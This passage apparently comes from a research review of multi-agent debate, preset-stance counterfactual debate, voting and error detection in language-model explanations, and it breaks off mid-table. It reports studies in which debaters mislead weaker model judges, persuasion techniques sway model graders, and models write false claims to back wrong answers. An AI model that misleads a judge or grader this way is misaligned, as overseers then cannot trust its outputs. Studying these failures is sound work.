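Argument graphs and logic programs reach a verdict by applying a fixed rule to whatever scores and premises the model supplies. In a debate, a critic first challenges each explanation and its premises, the explanation's defender replies, and a judge reads the exchange and decides. In the version closest to a check by rivals, the program also gives each debater a preset stance, which is an instruction to defend a particular answer regardless of what the model would otherwise have said.

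In *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a debate of this kind called Counterfactual Multi-Agent Debate. It targets errors that a model repeats no matter how often it is asked.

### Wrong answers that keep coming back

Fang and colleagues first measured how common these errors are. They examined GPT-3.5's mistakes under four existing methods on CommonsenseQA and on Hover, where the model decides whether several pieces of evidence together support a claim. In self-reflection, the model criticises its own answer and revises it. In self-contrast, it compares three answers reached from different prompts. In ordinary multi-agent debate, three copies of the model answer separately and then revise after reading each other's responses. Self-consistency here was a majority vote over seven samples.

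With self-reflection, self-contrast and ordinary debate, more than half of the errors were repeated wrong answers, meaning that the revision left the wrong answer unchanged or that all three first answers were the same wrong answer. The share was about 40% with self-consistency, where an error counted as repeated if six of the seven samples agreed on it.

Some of this agreement is due to chance. On a true-or-false question, if three independent answers are each wrong 40% of the time, 18% of the wrong majorities will be unanimous. That is far below half, and a vote can't correct the rest. If a model names the power supply as the cause in eight samples out of ten and the cable in the other two, a vote over seven samples picks the power supply 97% of the time, whether or not it is the cause.

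### A defender and a critic for each answer

Suppose the candidate answers for why the computer will not start are a failed power supply and a loose cable. The program prompts one agent, a copy of the model with its own instructions, to explain why the power supply is the correct answer, and prompts another to explain why the cable is. Each reply has to start from the assigned answer.

Each agent then faces its own critic. The critic's prompt includes a warning that the answer may be wrong and an instruction to persuade the agent of this. The critic of the power-supply explanation might object that an unplugged cable would also leave the machine dark, and the critic of the cable explanation might object that the user would have noticed. The agent replies by pointing out errors in the objection and restating its case. Another copy of the model acts as judge, reading both exchanges and choosing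 an answer. The two agents never argue with each other, and each critic has to attack its agent's explanation equally hard whether it is correct or wrong.

Debate still requires candidate answers, and the main experiments used only two per question. Two candidates cover every possible answer to a true-or-false question. On multiple-choice questions, Fang and colleagues took the most common of three chain-of-thought answers as one candidate and picked the other at random from the remaining options. The judge cannot choose the correct answer if it is not one of those two.

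Picking the rival answer at random limits how accurate the method can be. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, plain chain of thought was right 74.7% of the time and a vote over seven samples 77.3%. If the first candidate is right about that often, a random rival is the right answer in a quarter of the remaining cases, so even a perfect judge would score only 81 to 83%. The method scored 79.3%, so most of its errors were probably on questions where neither side defended the right answer.

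Adding candidate answers did not solve this. In a test with 100 questions from each dataset, accuracy fell as the number of defended answers rose, even though a longer list is more likely to include the right one. Fang and colleagues suspect that too many arguments for wrong answers confuse the judge. This is a serious limitation for a diagnosis with ten possible causes.

### What the critic adds

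The following scores are for GPT-3.5. Hover and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a paragraph) are scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. CosmosQA (reading comprehension that needs common sense) and CommonsenseQA are scored by accuracy.

| Test set | Chain of thought | Best earlier method | Preset stances with critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, three reasoning steps | 0.6108 | 0.6476 | 0.6757 |
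| Hover, four reasoning steps | 0.5886 | 0.6178 | 0.6361 |
| BoolQ | 0.7767 | 0.8267 | 0.8366 |
| CosmosQA | 0.7833 | 0.8133 | 0.8267 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.7467 | 0.7733 | 0.7933 |

The method came first on every set, but often narrowly. CosmosQA and CommonsenseQA had 300 questions each, so its leads over the best earlier method were four and six questions. The Hover results are firmer because those sets were larger, with 1,835 and 1,039 claims. Despite the paper's title, all of these scores measure answers, and nobody checked whether the winning explanations contained false claims.

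A more revealing experiment removed the debate and showed the judge only the explanations written for each answer. Another version replaced the debate with a reflection on each explanation, and a third replaced it with three rounds of ordinary multi-agent debate. The Hover column uses a sample of 300 claims, so its first score differs from the one above.

| What the judge read | Hover, three steps | CosmosQA | CommonsenseQA |
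|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, objections and replies | 0.6815 | 0.8267 | 0.7933 |
| Explanations only | 0.6027 | 0.7633 | 0.7500 |
| Explanations and self-reflections | 0.6063 | 0.7800 | 0.7600 |
| Explanations and an ordinary debate | 0.6224 | 0.6767 | 0.7200 |

On CosmosQA, the judge scored 0.7633 when it read only the explanations, below the 0.7833 for plain chain of thought, even though the program had used more computation to generate a rival explanation for every answer. The gap is only six questions out of 300, too few to establish harm, and on CommonsenseQA the judge scored slightly above chain of thought. The figures do rule out any large benefit from untested rival explanations. Adding the objections and replies helped the judge answer 19 more questions correctly on CosmosQA and 13 more on CommonsenseQA.

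A fluent model can write a plausible case for almost anything. Dalal and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-3.5 produced valid proofs of wrong answers. On CosmosQA, the judge could have roughly matched the performance of chain of thought by always keeping the model's usual answer. Instead, it evidently switched from right answers to random ones more often than the reverse.

Li and colleagues improved their results with untested justifications, but used them only to decide how much to trust the original answer. A rival explanation may therefore be good enough to flag the original for review without being good enough to replace it. A check that rewrites answers also needs to test the rival explanation.

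Fang and colleagues removed the critic and the defence together, so the experiment doesn't show which part of that stage matters. Accuracy fell with additional rounds of debate, perhaps because the agents drifted back to the model's usual answer. The standard version therefore uses one round.

### Debate against voting

On CommonsenseQA, Counterfactual Multi-Agent Debate used 2,468 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per question, compared with 723 for the seven-sample vote and 103 for a single chain of thought. A vote over about 24 samples would have used about as many tokens as the debate, but Fang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

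In ordinary debate, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, copies of a language model usually revise their answers for two or three rounds, and a vote then decides the final answer. The copies are not assigned positions. Voting over independent answers already helps, so a fair test has to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the vote. Researchers have run such tests on ordinary debate.

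Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, found that debate did not reliably outperform self-consistency and similar methods. Some forms of debate improved a great deal after tuning, particularly when it adjusted how readily the agents agreed with each other, and could then beat every alternative tested. Debate is therefore not necessarily worse than self-consistency, but it is harder to set up well.

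*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. The experiments used five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B on seven sets of questions. Voting without debate averaged 76.9% accuracy for Qwen and 72.4% for Llama, while the best form of debate averaged 73.8% and 69.9%. Voting alone also took less computation because it skipped the rounds.

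Qwen's gap comes from one collection of 100 arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and the form of debate that did best overall scored 76%. Without those problems, Qwen averages 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with debate, and Llama's gap shrinks to about 2 points. With three copies of GPT-4 on four of the collections, debate and voting scored within 2 points of each other. On these figures, debate is usually no more accurate than voting and is occasionally much less accurate.

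Choi and colleagues also found a possible reason why earlier studies had favoured debate. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% when final answers were extracted with the procedure from Du's study. When the prompt required a fixed format for the final answer, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Du's procedure had missed correct answers, and it missed more of them for voting than for debate.

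### Why discussion might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which each agent has a weight for every possible answer. The probability that an agent gives a particular answer is that answer's share of the agent's total weight. After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents, including itself, that gave that answer.

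Let p be the probability that an agent gives the right answer, A its total weight and n the number of agents whose answers it reads. The right answer then has a weight of pA. If those n agents are also right with an average probability of p, they add np to that weight on average. The expected probability in the next round is

E[p′] = (pA + np) / (A + n) = p.

Suppose five agents each give the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, so p = 0.6. If all five answer correctly, p rises to 8/10. If only one does, p falls to 4/10. The average of p over all possible outcomes is still 0.6. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

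Voting helps in this model. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. After one round of discussion, the majority is correct only 66.7% of the time, because the agents have all read the same answers and tend to be wrong together. The theorem is about the average agent's accuracy, and the vote can become slightly less accurate even when that average stays the same.

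The derivation assumes that agents respond only to the number of votes for each answer and ignore the reasons. It also assumes that the peers each agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition, but Choi and colleagues show that three agents in a line may not. Finally, the derivation assumes that every agent reports an answer drawn from its own weights.

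The theorem's most important assumption is that agents ignore each other's reasons. People expect debate to help because one participant can point out an error that the others then recognise, but an agent that only counts votes cannot recognise errors this way. The theorem shows only that sharing votes adds nothing beyond counting them, so experiments are needed to determine whether sharing arguments helps.

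Several later papers keep the framework and relax this assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected accuracy rises if agents weight each other's answers by a confidence that correlates with being right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) lets each agent add its own critique of what it has read, and derives a steady improvement if training makes those critiques favour the truth. Hu and colleagues (2025) prove that debate beats the first vote under certain conditions, a result that *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents alongside the theorem. All these results get the benefit by assuming that an agent can tell good answers from bad ones better than chance. They identify this ability as something to measure, but do not show that a given model has it.

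Another argument, which *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) attributes to Shin, is that discussion without outside sources can only lose information about the truth. That is correct in the technical sense of information, but discussion can still improve accuracy. For example, listing the factors of a large number adds no information, because the number already determines them, but it lets a reader see at once that the number isn't prime. A good objection may help in the same way.

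Accuracy varied more between rounds than Choi and colleagues' phrase "essentially flat" suggests. On formal logic questions, the average accuracy of the Qwen agents fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. On arithmetic, the Llama agents rose from 63.4% in the first round to 69.8% in the second. Real agents respond to more than vote counts, and this can raise or lower their accuracy.

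### Whether preset stances escape the theorem

In Counterfactual Multi-Agent Debate, each agent defends the stance the program assigned to it, not an answer drawn from its own weights. Each candidate answer also has exactly one defender, so a judge who only counted defenders would have to guess. The theorem therefore does not apply to this method.

The theorem doesn't apply when positions are assigned, so accuracy can fall as well as rise. Assigning positions also discards information about how often the model gives each answer. If a model gives the cable as the cause in seven samples out of ten, self-consistency uses that frequency, but the judge in a debate sees one case for the cable and one for the power supply. The judge has to rely on its own knowledge and on true answers being easier to defend.

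Fang and colleagues tested the second of these on Hover. They told both defenders to hold their positions and recorded which ones switched after one objection. The defenders ended up agreeing in more than half of the cases. The defender of the wrong answer switched in roughly 34% of cases and the defender of the right answer in roughly 24%, so the right answer won about 59% of the debates that ended in agreement. When neither defender switched, the judge chose the right answer about two-thirds of the time. The method relies on the right answer having an advantage in debate, and that advantage was modest here.

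Other assigned debates have done worse. In an earlier method by Liang and colleagues, one agent defends a given answer and another attacks it. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) tested this method with Qwen2.5-7B on multi-step questions. The method scored 55.0% on HotpotQA, 62.6% on 2Wiki and 34.2% on MuSiQue, compared with 59.2%, 66.4% and 45.4% for plain chain of thought. The paper's own method, which scored 67.2%, 76.0% and 55.0%, finds the point where the agents' reasoning diverges and has them debate only that point, free to revise their positions. This design is encouraging for checking explanations because it directs the argument at a particular claim.

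Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to the agents' incentives. An agent that has to win from an assigned position gains by misleading the judge, and they argue that such debates turn into cheap talk, in which agents can freely send messages whether or not they are true. Debates that aim at consensus instead suppress useful disagreement. Their alternative asks agents to help the judge with informative, truthful messages, and it detected errors better than both kinds of debate.

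### Newer models

Results from 2026 still do not show a general advantage for debate over voting. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested small models with three agents and three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four tasks, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine samples from the same model. On CommonsenseQA, voting won by 2.3 points. Almost all of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of their initial majority answers that were wrong, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models, so the choice of models may matter more than the number of rounds.

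*When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B gained little from debate over voting, while Qwen3-4B, from a later generation, improved from round to round. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) includes a test with the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, which works through a problem at length before answering. On difficult general-knowledge questions, a single agent scored 85%, agents that each corrected themselves alone scored 87%, and debate scored 90%. Debate used 14.6 times as many tokens as the single agent. On hard arithmetic problems, debate lowered the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly from 75% to 73%, so for some questions it left no agent with the right answer.

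These studies all use ordinary debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of assigned positions. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as mirror life or supersonic aircraft, and another copy argued for a false one. Each spoke three times, in at most 100 words. A weaker model judged which statement was true before and after reading the debate. The study used 100 pairs of statements and presented each debate in both orders.

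| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Human judges in the same study did benefit. The model judges had little room to improve because they were already accurate. The same would apply when checking explanations that are mostly right, where a persuasive argument for a false statement could overturn more correct judgments than there are errors to fix.

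Carro and colleagues also put a true or false general belief about the subject into the judge's instructions. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. With a true belief, it rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. In both cases, debate moved its judgments further towards the belief it had been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but was still usually wrong. This matters for Counterfactual Multi-Agent Debate because its judge is the same model that kept repeating the wrong answer, and it may keep that answer even after assigned positions ensure that it reads the other side.

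Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, got better results by not assigning positions. One model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic decides for itself whether to agree, and a weaker judge labels the solution right or wrong. With the standard prompts, adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over letting the solver argue alone in three of five model pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. It made no difference in the other two.

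Removing the later replies had no measurable effect either. If the same holds for preset stances, the critic's first objection may account for most of Fang and colleagues' gain, and the defence could be left out. A critic that is allowed to agree is also less likely to invent faults in a sound explanation. However, it may share the solver's error and raise no objection, which is the case preset stances were meant to cover.

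### What sways a model judge

A judge can also favour one side for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as its position in the debate. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work found that model judges favour whoever speaks last, and *CRAwDAD* (2025) leaves out the judge partly for the same reason. In Counterfactual Multi-Agent Debate, each defender has the last word against its own critic, which treats the candidates equally. But the judge still reads one exchange before the other, and Fang and colleagues do not report swapping them. Shuffling greatly affected Li and colleagues' trust scores, so it is probably worth the extra calls here too.

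Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that model judges can also prefer a longer response even when the additional text doesn't improve it. A word limit for each speech, like the one Carro and colleagues set, removes most of this advantage. But it may hurt a true explanation that takes longer to state, so the limit has to suit the question.

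Confident or emotional wording is harder to control. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added seven persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, to math solutions that a model had to grade. The techniques affected the grades even though the model only had to judge whether each solution was correct. Warning prompts reduced the effect without removing it. In a debate with preset stances, the instruction to persuade encourages every speaker to use such language. A program could rewrite the speeches in neutral wording before the judge sees them, but it would then need to check that it had preserved the arguments.

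Adding judges helps only partly. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from increasing a panel from three model judges to seven. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Voting independently after the debate was more accurate. Discussion did help panels of seven judges from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. A program that uses several judges should therefore not let them confer unless they come from different models.

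No arrangement of speakers protects the judge from a fabricated reason it cannot check. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), models debated questions with an accompanying text that was either accurate or deliberately altered. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70% after one round to 96% after three when the text was accurate, but fell from 57% to 46% when it was altered. All five models tested were less accurate on the altered texts after the third round than after the first. More rounds of debate made the judges follow the text more closely, whether or not it was true.

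A critic does not solve the problem of the invented software update for the dead computer either. Without the manufacturer's records, it can challenge the claim but not disprove it, and the defender can repeat the claim with more detail.

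## How well models find errors in their own explanations

A critic or judge can act only on errors it detects. Two rates describe how well a model detects errors: the share of false claims it flags, and the share of correct claims it flags by mistake (false alarms). Some studies measure only the first rate because every item they test is wrong.

### False claims that a model rejects when asked separately

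Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether models can recognize false claims in their own explanations. They gave ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, and it always was. The second asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. The third listed twelve flights and asked whether they connected two cities, and they never did. To justify a wrong answer, a model therefore had to make a specific false claim, such as an incorrect factorization of a prime number.

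ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began more than 95% of their answers with "yes" or "no", before any reasoning. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no. On average, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims this way and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for this pattern, in which a model that has given a wrong answer writes further false claims consistent with it.

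How often the models rejected their own errors varied widely by task. ChatGPT rejected 97% of its nonexistent flights, which it could check against the prompt, but only 37% of its false factors. GPT-4's lowest rate was 74%, on the senator questions. For example, it claimed that Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth College, and repeated this when asked separately. Asking in a new conversation removes the pressure to be consistent with the first answer, but it doesn't help when the model has the fact wrong.

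The study also doesn't report how often the models rejected correct claims, because the researchers retested only claims from wrong answers. A model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. ChatGPT clearly did not reject every claim about factors, but some of GPT-4's 87% could come from a general tendency to reject claims.

Prompting the models to think step by step cut wrong answers to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Models that reason before answering should therefore snowball less often than these two did without the prompt. The risk remains when a model writes its explanation after the answer. GPT-4 could recognise the false claim in 55 of the 58 wrong answers it still gave with the step-by-step prompt.

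### Finding the step that went wrong

Zhang and colleagues chose the suspect claim before asking about it, but a model that checks a whole explanation has to find the claim itself. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested this ability in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, using 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five artificial tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, deducing an order from clues, arithmetic, and completing sequences of brackets. For the first four tasks, at least three people read each chain and marked the first wrong step, with almost perfect agreement. A program did most of the marking for the fifth.

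Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, but was right only 52.9% of the time. PaLM 2 stayed below 25% and GPT-3.5 below 15% with every prompt.

The researchers tried three prompts. In the first, they showed the model the whole chain and asked where the mistake was. In the second, they asked for a yes or no on each step in turn, and in the third, they had the model reason about each step before judging it. The GPT-4 figures below pool the four tasks that people annotated, with 1,058 chains that contained a mistake and 142 that did not.

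| Prompt | Mistakes located exactly | Flawless chains flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain at once | 42% | 28% |
| Yes or no for each step | 53% | 32% |
| Reasoning about each step | 43% | 51% |

More checking did not reliably find more mistakes, and it raised more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues suggest that false alarms increase because each extra call gives the model another chance to object. If a check wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, independently each time, it will flag 46% of flawless chains with twelve steps, about the average length in the word-sorting task. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks, which the pooled figures don't show. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step, it located 92% of the mistakes in the task with swapped objects but only 11% of those in logical deduction.

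To measure repair separately, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of each mistake. A program cut the reasoning off just before the wrong step and had the model rewrite that step, up to eight times, until it differed from the original. The model then continued to a new answer. Depending on the task, this corrected 18 to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5 to 22% when the program restarted from a random step, so knowing the location helped a good deal. But most wrong answers stayed wrong, and nothing in the procedure required the model to understand its mistake, so the paper's title overstates the result.

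The procedure also made up to 11% of the correct answers wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on the swapped-objects task, it would raise the accuracy of a model that starts at 50% to 68.6%, but lower the accuracy of one that starts at 99% to 92.8%. Even with perfect error location, the procedure can therefore reduce accuracy when few answers are wrong to begin with.

Other methods try to find the errors by prompting alone. SelfCheck, by Miao, Teh and Rainforth, has a model check its own reasoning step by step without seeing worked examples. Tyen and colleagues did not test SelfCheck, but they cite earlier findings that revision by prompting alone works for style, while reasoning tasks need outside feedback. All five models they tested are long out of date.

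### The same error in someone else's text

A model may also overlook an error because the error is in its own text. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same wrong answers either at the start of the model's reply, for the model to continue, or in the user's message. Asked for 1 + 1, a model whose reply already began with "3" stopped without correcting it, but when the user proposed 3, it objected and gave the right answer.

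The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors that GPT-4.1 inserted, and 448 mathematical solutions with errors that language models had really made. Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of items on which the model still reaches the right final answer. If a model recovers from 60% of the errors in the user's message and 21% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.21/0.60 = 65%. Because the measure is a ratio, recovery rates of 6% and 2.1% would give the same result, so it doesn't show how many errors a model misses.

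Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In reasoning models it was small and sometimes negative, meaning they recovered slightly more often from errors in their own text than from errors in other text. Newer models are mostly reasoning models, so the 64.5% average is a poor guide to them.

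Tsui traces the difference to training data. Half or more of the examples in ordinary training sets contain no word such as "Wait" or "However" that signals a correction, while examples from two large collections of reasoning traces typically contain dozens. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-14B with reasoning off rose from 11.7% accuracy to 86.8%, slightly above its 84.3% with reasoning on. This shows that the models could have corrected many of these errors. However, every item in the benchmark starts from a wrong answer, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

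Inserted errors may also be easier to catch than errors models make themselves. Tsui took a second group of errors from models' own output, including mathematical ones from ProcessBench, a benchmark for identifying faulty steps. When the program presented these errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them.

That is far below the 67% and 87% that Zhang and colleagues found, although those errors were also the models' own. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues chose tasks whose false claims are easy to verify. They also extracted the false claim and asked a narrow question about it, while Tsui's models had to find the error and then reach the right answer. Both studies further support using a fresh conversation, and the contrast between them suggests asking about one claim at a time, though this creates more chances for a false alarm.

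### Noticing a fault without naming it

A model may detect that something is wrong without being able to identify the error. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) tests this with the Elenchos framework. A model receives a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a small set of expression-rewriting rules that can represent any computation), and a second version in which the researchers may have changed some rules. It must decide whether anything has changed and infer which rules would explain any difference in behaviour.

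Steiglechner and colleagues tested models on abduction in Peirce's sense, with the advantage that the researchers knew the true cause. They report that both mid-tier and frontier models often recognised that a system had changed but struggled to identify which rules had changed. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. More reasoning brought modest improvements, though the researchers call that evidence preliminary.

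The systems were artificial, and the models were not checking their own explanations. Still, the result is recent (July 2026) and matches the older finding that GPT-4 was better at detecting that a reasoning chain contained a mistake than at locating it. A model with this weakness could usefully mark an explanation for review, but if it also had to rewrite the explanation, it might well change the wrong claim.

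Some errors can be found from the text alone. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), a model judged whether someone had tampered with a chain of thought. One altered chain answered a chemistry question with a fact about the Amazon rainforest, and the model noticed that the fact was irrelevant. In a physics problem, a Qwen model noticed that the calculation supported option D while the conclusion named option C. An invented recall of a power supply could not be found this way, because it would be consistent with the rest of the explanation.

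In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) detect hallucinations from a model's internal state rather than from what its explanation says. They slightly alter that state at the end of the model's reasoning, just before it answers, and record whether the answer changes, expecting wrong answers to change more easily. They use these cases to train a small add-on that separates stable from unstable answers, so a detector needs no repeated sampling after training. They report a detection score of 86.64% on TruthfulQA.

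They also found that errors were sometimes harder to detect when the model's internal state included its reasoning, perhaps because reasoning can vary in many ways unrelated to whether the answer is right. Their method requires access to that internal state, and it assesses only the answer, so it cannot identify a false claim in the explanation. A firmly held misconception would probably persist through the disturbance, just as it does when the question is asked again.

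### Words that point to another answer

Citing evidence for a different answer might also be a sign that an explanation is wrong. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, looked for such evidence in DeepSeek-R1's explanations of how it had classified about 102,000 texts. The model sorted film reviews (IMDB) into positive and negative, news articles (AG News) into four topics, and short descriptions (WikiOntology) into categories such as albums and companies.

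For each collection, Patil trained a simple classifier that gives every word a weight for or against each label. For each text, the program took up to five of the strongest words for the classifier's label and up to five against it, then measured what share of each group appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. The figures below are for a logistic regression classifier.

| Collection | Supporting words mentioned, right answers | Supporting words mentioned, wrong answers | Contradicting words mentioned, right answers | Contradicting words mentioned, wrong answers |
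|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| AG News | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| IMDB | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

In every collection, explanations of wrong answers mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones than explanations of correct answers did. These words also seem to affect the model's answers. Compared with deleting random words from the news articles, deleting the contradicting words corrected 270 answers and made 98 wrong.

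A contradicting word is a weak warning sign, though. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 3.1% of the WikiOntology texts. The table's figures imply that the chance of an error rises to only about 5% if its explanation mentions a contradicting word picked at random from the program's list. On AG News, it rises from 15% to 22%. Counting several words together might work better, but Patil did not test the pattern as an error detector.

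Whether a word counts as contradicting depends on the simple classifier's label, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a review positive, while DeepSeek-R1 labels it negative and cites the word "boring". The program counts "boring" as contradicting evidence, although it supports DeepSeek-R1's answer. The asymmetry may therefore partly reflect disagreement between the two models, which a program could detect by comparing their labels without reading any explanation.

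Both signals also depend on a classifier trained on labelled examples, and nobody is likely to have those for an open question such as why a computer won't start. Where such examples exist, the signals could help decide which explanations to check more closely, but they are too weak to justify rejecting any.

### When most claims are true

The figures for ValidArgLLM showed that most flags can be false alarms when errors are rare. To work this out for any check, let π be the share of claims that are false, r the share of false claims that the check catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

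precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

Suppose 3% of claims are false, roughly the share that Desai and colleagues found, and a check flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 24 of the 30 false ones and 97 of the 970 true ones. Only 24 of the 121 flagged claims, or about 20%, are false.

The same check would look far better on most test sets used to evaluate such methods. In the table, both of the check's rates stay fixed and only the share of items with an error changes.

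| Share with an error | Where this share occurs | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | Chains that people annotated for Tyen and colleagues | 98% |
| 50% | Claims in the tests by Freedman and colleagues | 89% |
| 30 to 40% | Galitsky's tests of counter-abduction | 77 to 84% |
| 3% | Outside facts in the study by Desai and colleagues | 20% |
| 1% | Upper end of Galitsky's estimate for his source collections | 7% |

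Galitsky's own system had a false-alarm rate of 9% and an average F1 of 0.86. If 35% of the items contained an error, it must have caught about 88% of the errors. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 23% of its alarms would be correct if only 3% of the items contained an error.

GPT-4 would have done no better on the reasoning chains. When it judged each step with a yes or no, it flagged 32% of the flawless chains. If one chain in ten contained a mistake, at most about a quarter of the chains it flagged would be flawed, even if it caught every mistake. Newer models may have much better rates, but a score from a test set full of errors can't show this unless the false-alarm rate is also published.

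When errors are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision more than catching more errors does. If the check in the first example caught every false claim, its precision would rise only from 20% to 24%. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 10% to 2.5% would raise precision to about 50%, even if the check caught no more errors.

How precise a check needs to be depends on what happens to the claims it flags. The check saves a human reader a lot of reading, because the 121 flagged claims include 24 of the 30 false ones, whereas 121 claims picked at random would include about four false ones. But a program that automatically rewrites every flagged claim would alter 97 true claims along with the 24 false ones.

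A second check on the flagged claims can improve precision. If it has the same two rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it will flag about 19 of the 24 false claims and about 10 of the 97 true ones, which raises precision to 66%. However, 11 of the original 30 errors then go undetected. Running the same model again would not improve precision this much, because it would probably repeat many of its false alarms.

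## Revising an explanation after a challenge

After a check flags an explanation, the program can show the model the objection and ask for a new version. The revision may correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Most studies of revision score the answers rather than the explanations, because answers are easier to score.

### Answers repaired and answers spoiled

Let a be the share of answers that are right before the challenge, d the share of wrong answers that the check detects, r the share of those that the revision repairs, and f the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

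net change in accuracy = (1 − a)·d·r − a·f.

Suppose 90% of the original answers are right (a = 0.9), the check detects 60% of the wrong ones (d = 0.6), and the revision repairs half of those it detects (r = 0.5). Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, the check detects 60 of them, and the revision repairs 30. Accuracy stays at 90% if the program also spoils 30 of the 900 right answers, so the break-even value of f, the share of right answers spoiled, is about 3.3%. If f is 3%, the program spoils 27 right answers and accuracy rises to 90.3%. If f is 5%, it spoils 45 and accuracy falls to 88.5%.

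The spoiling rate f is usually lower than the false-alarm rate, because a model can keep a right answer after a mistaken objection. In this example, a check that flags 10% of right answers breaks even when revision spoils one in three of those flagged answers.

Setting the net change to zero gives the initial accuracy above which revision does harm:

a = d·r / (d·r + f).

The figures that Tyen and colleagues calculated for the swapped-objects task imply that their procedure corrected about 44% of wrong answers but made about 7% of right answers wrong. At those rates, it would lower accuracy for any model that already answers more than about 87% of questions correctly.

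### Revision without new information

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside information. The model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent on school mathematics (GSM8K), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA).

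| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping once correct | Revised twice, no outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
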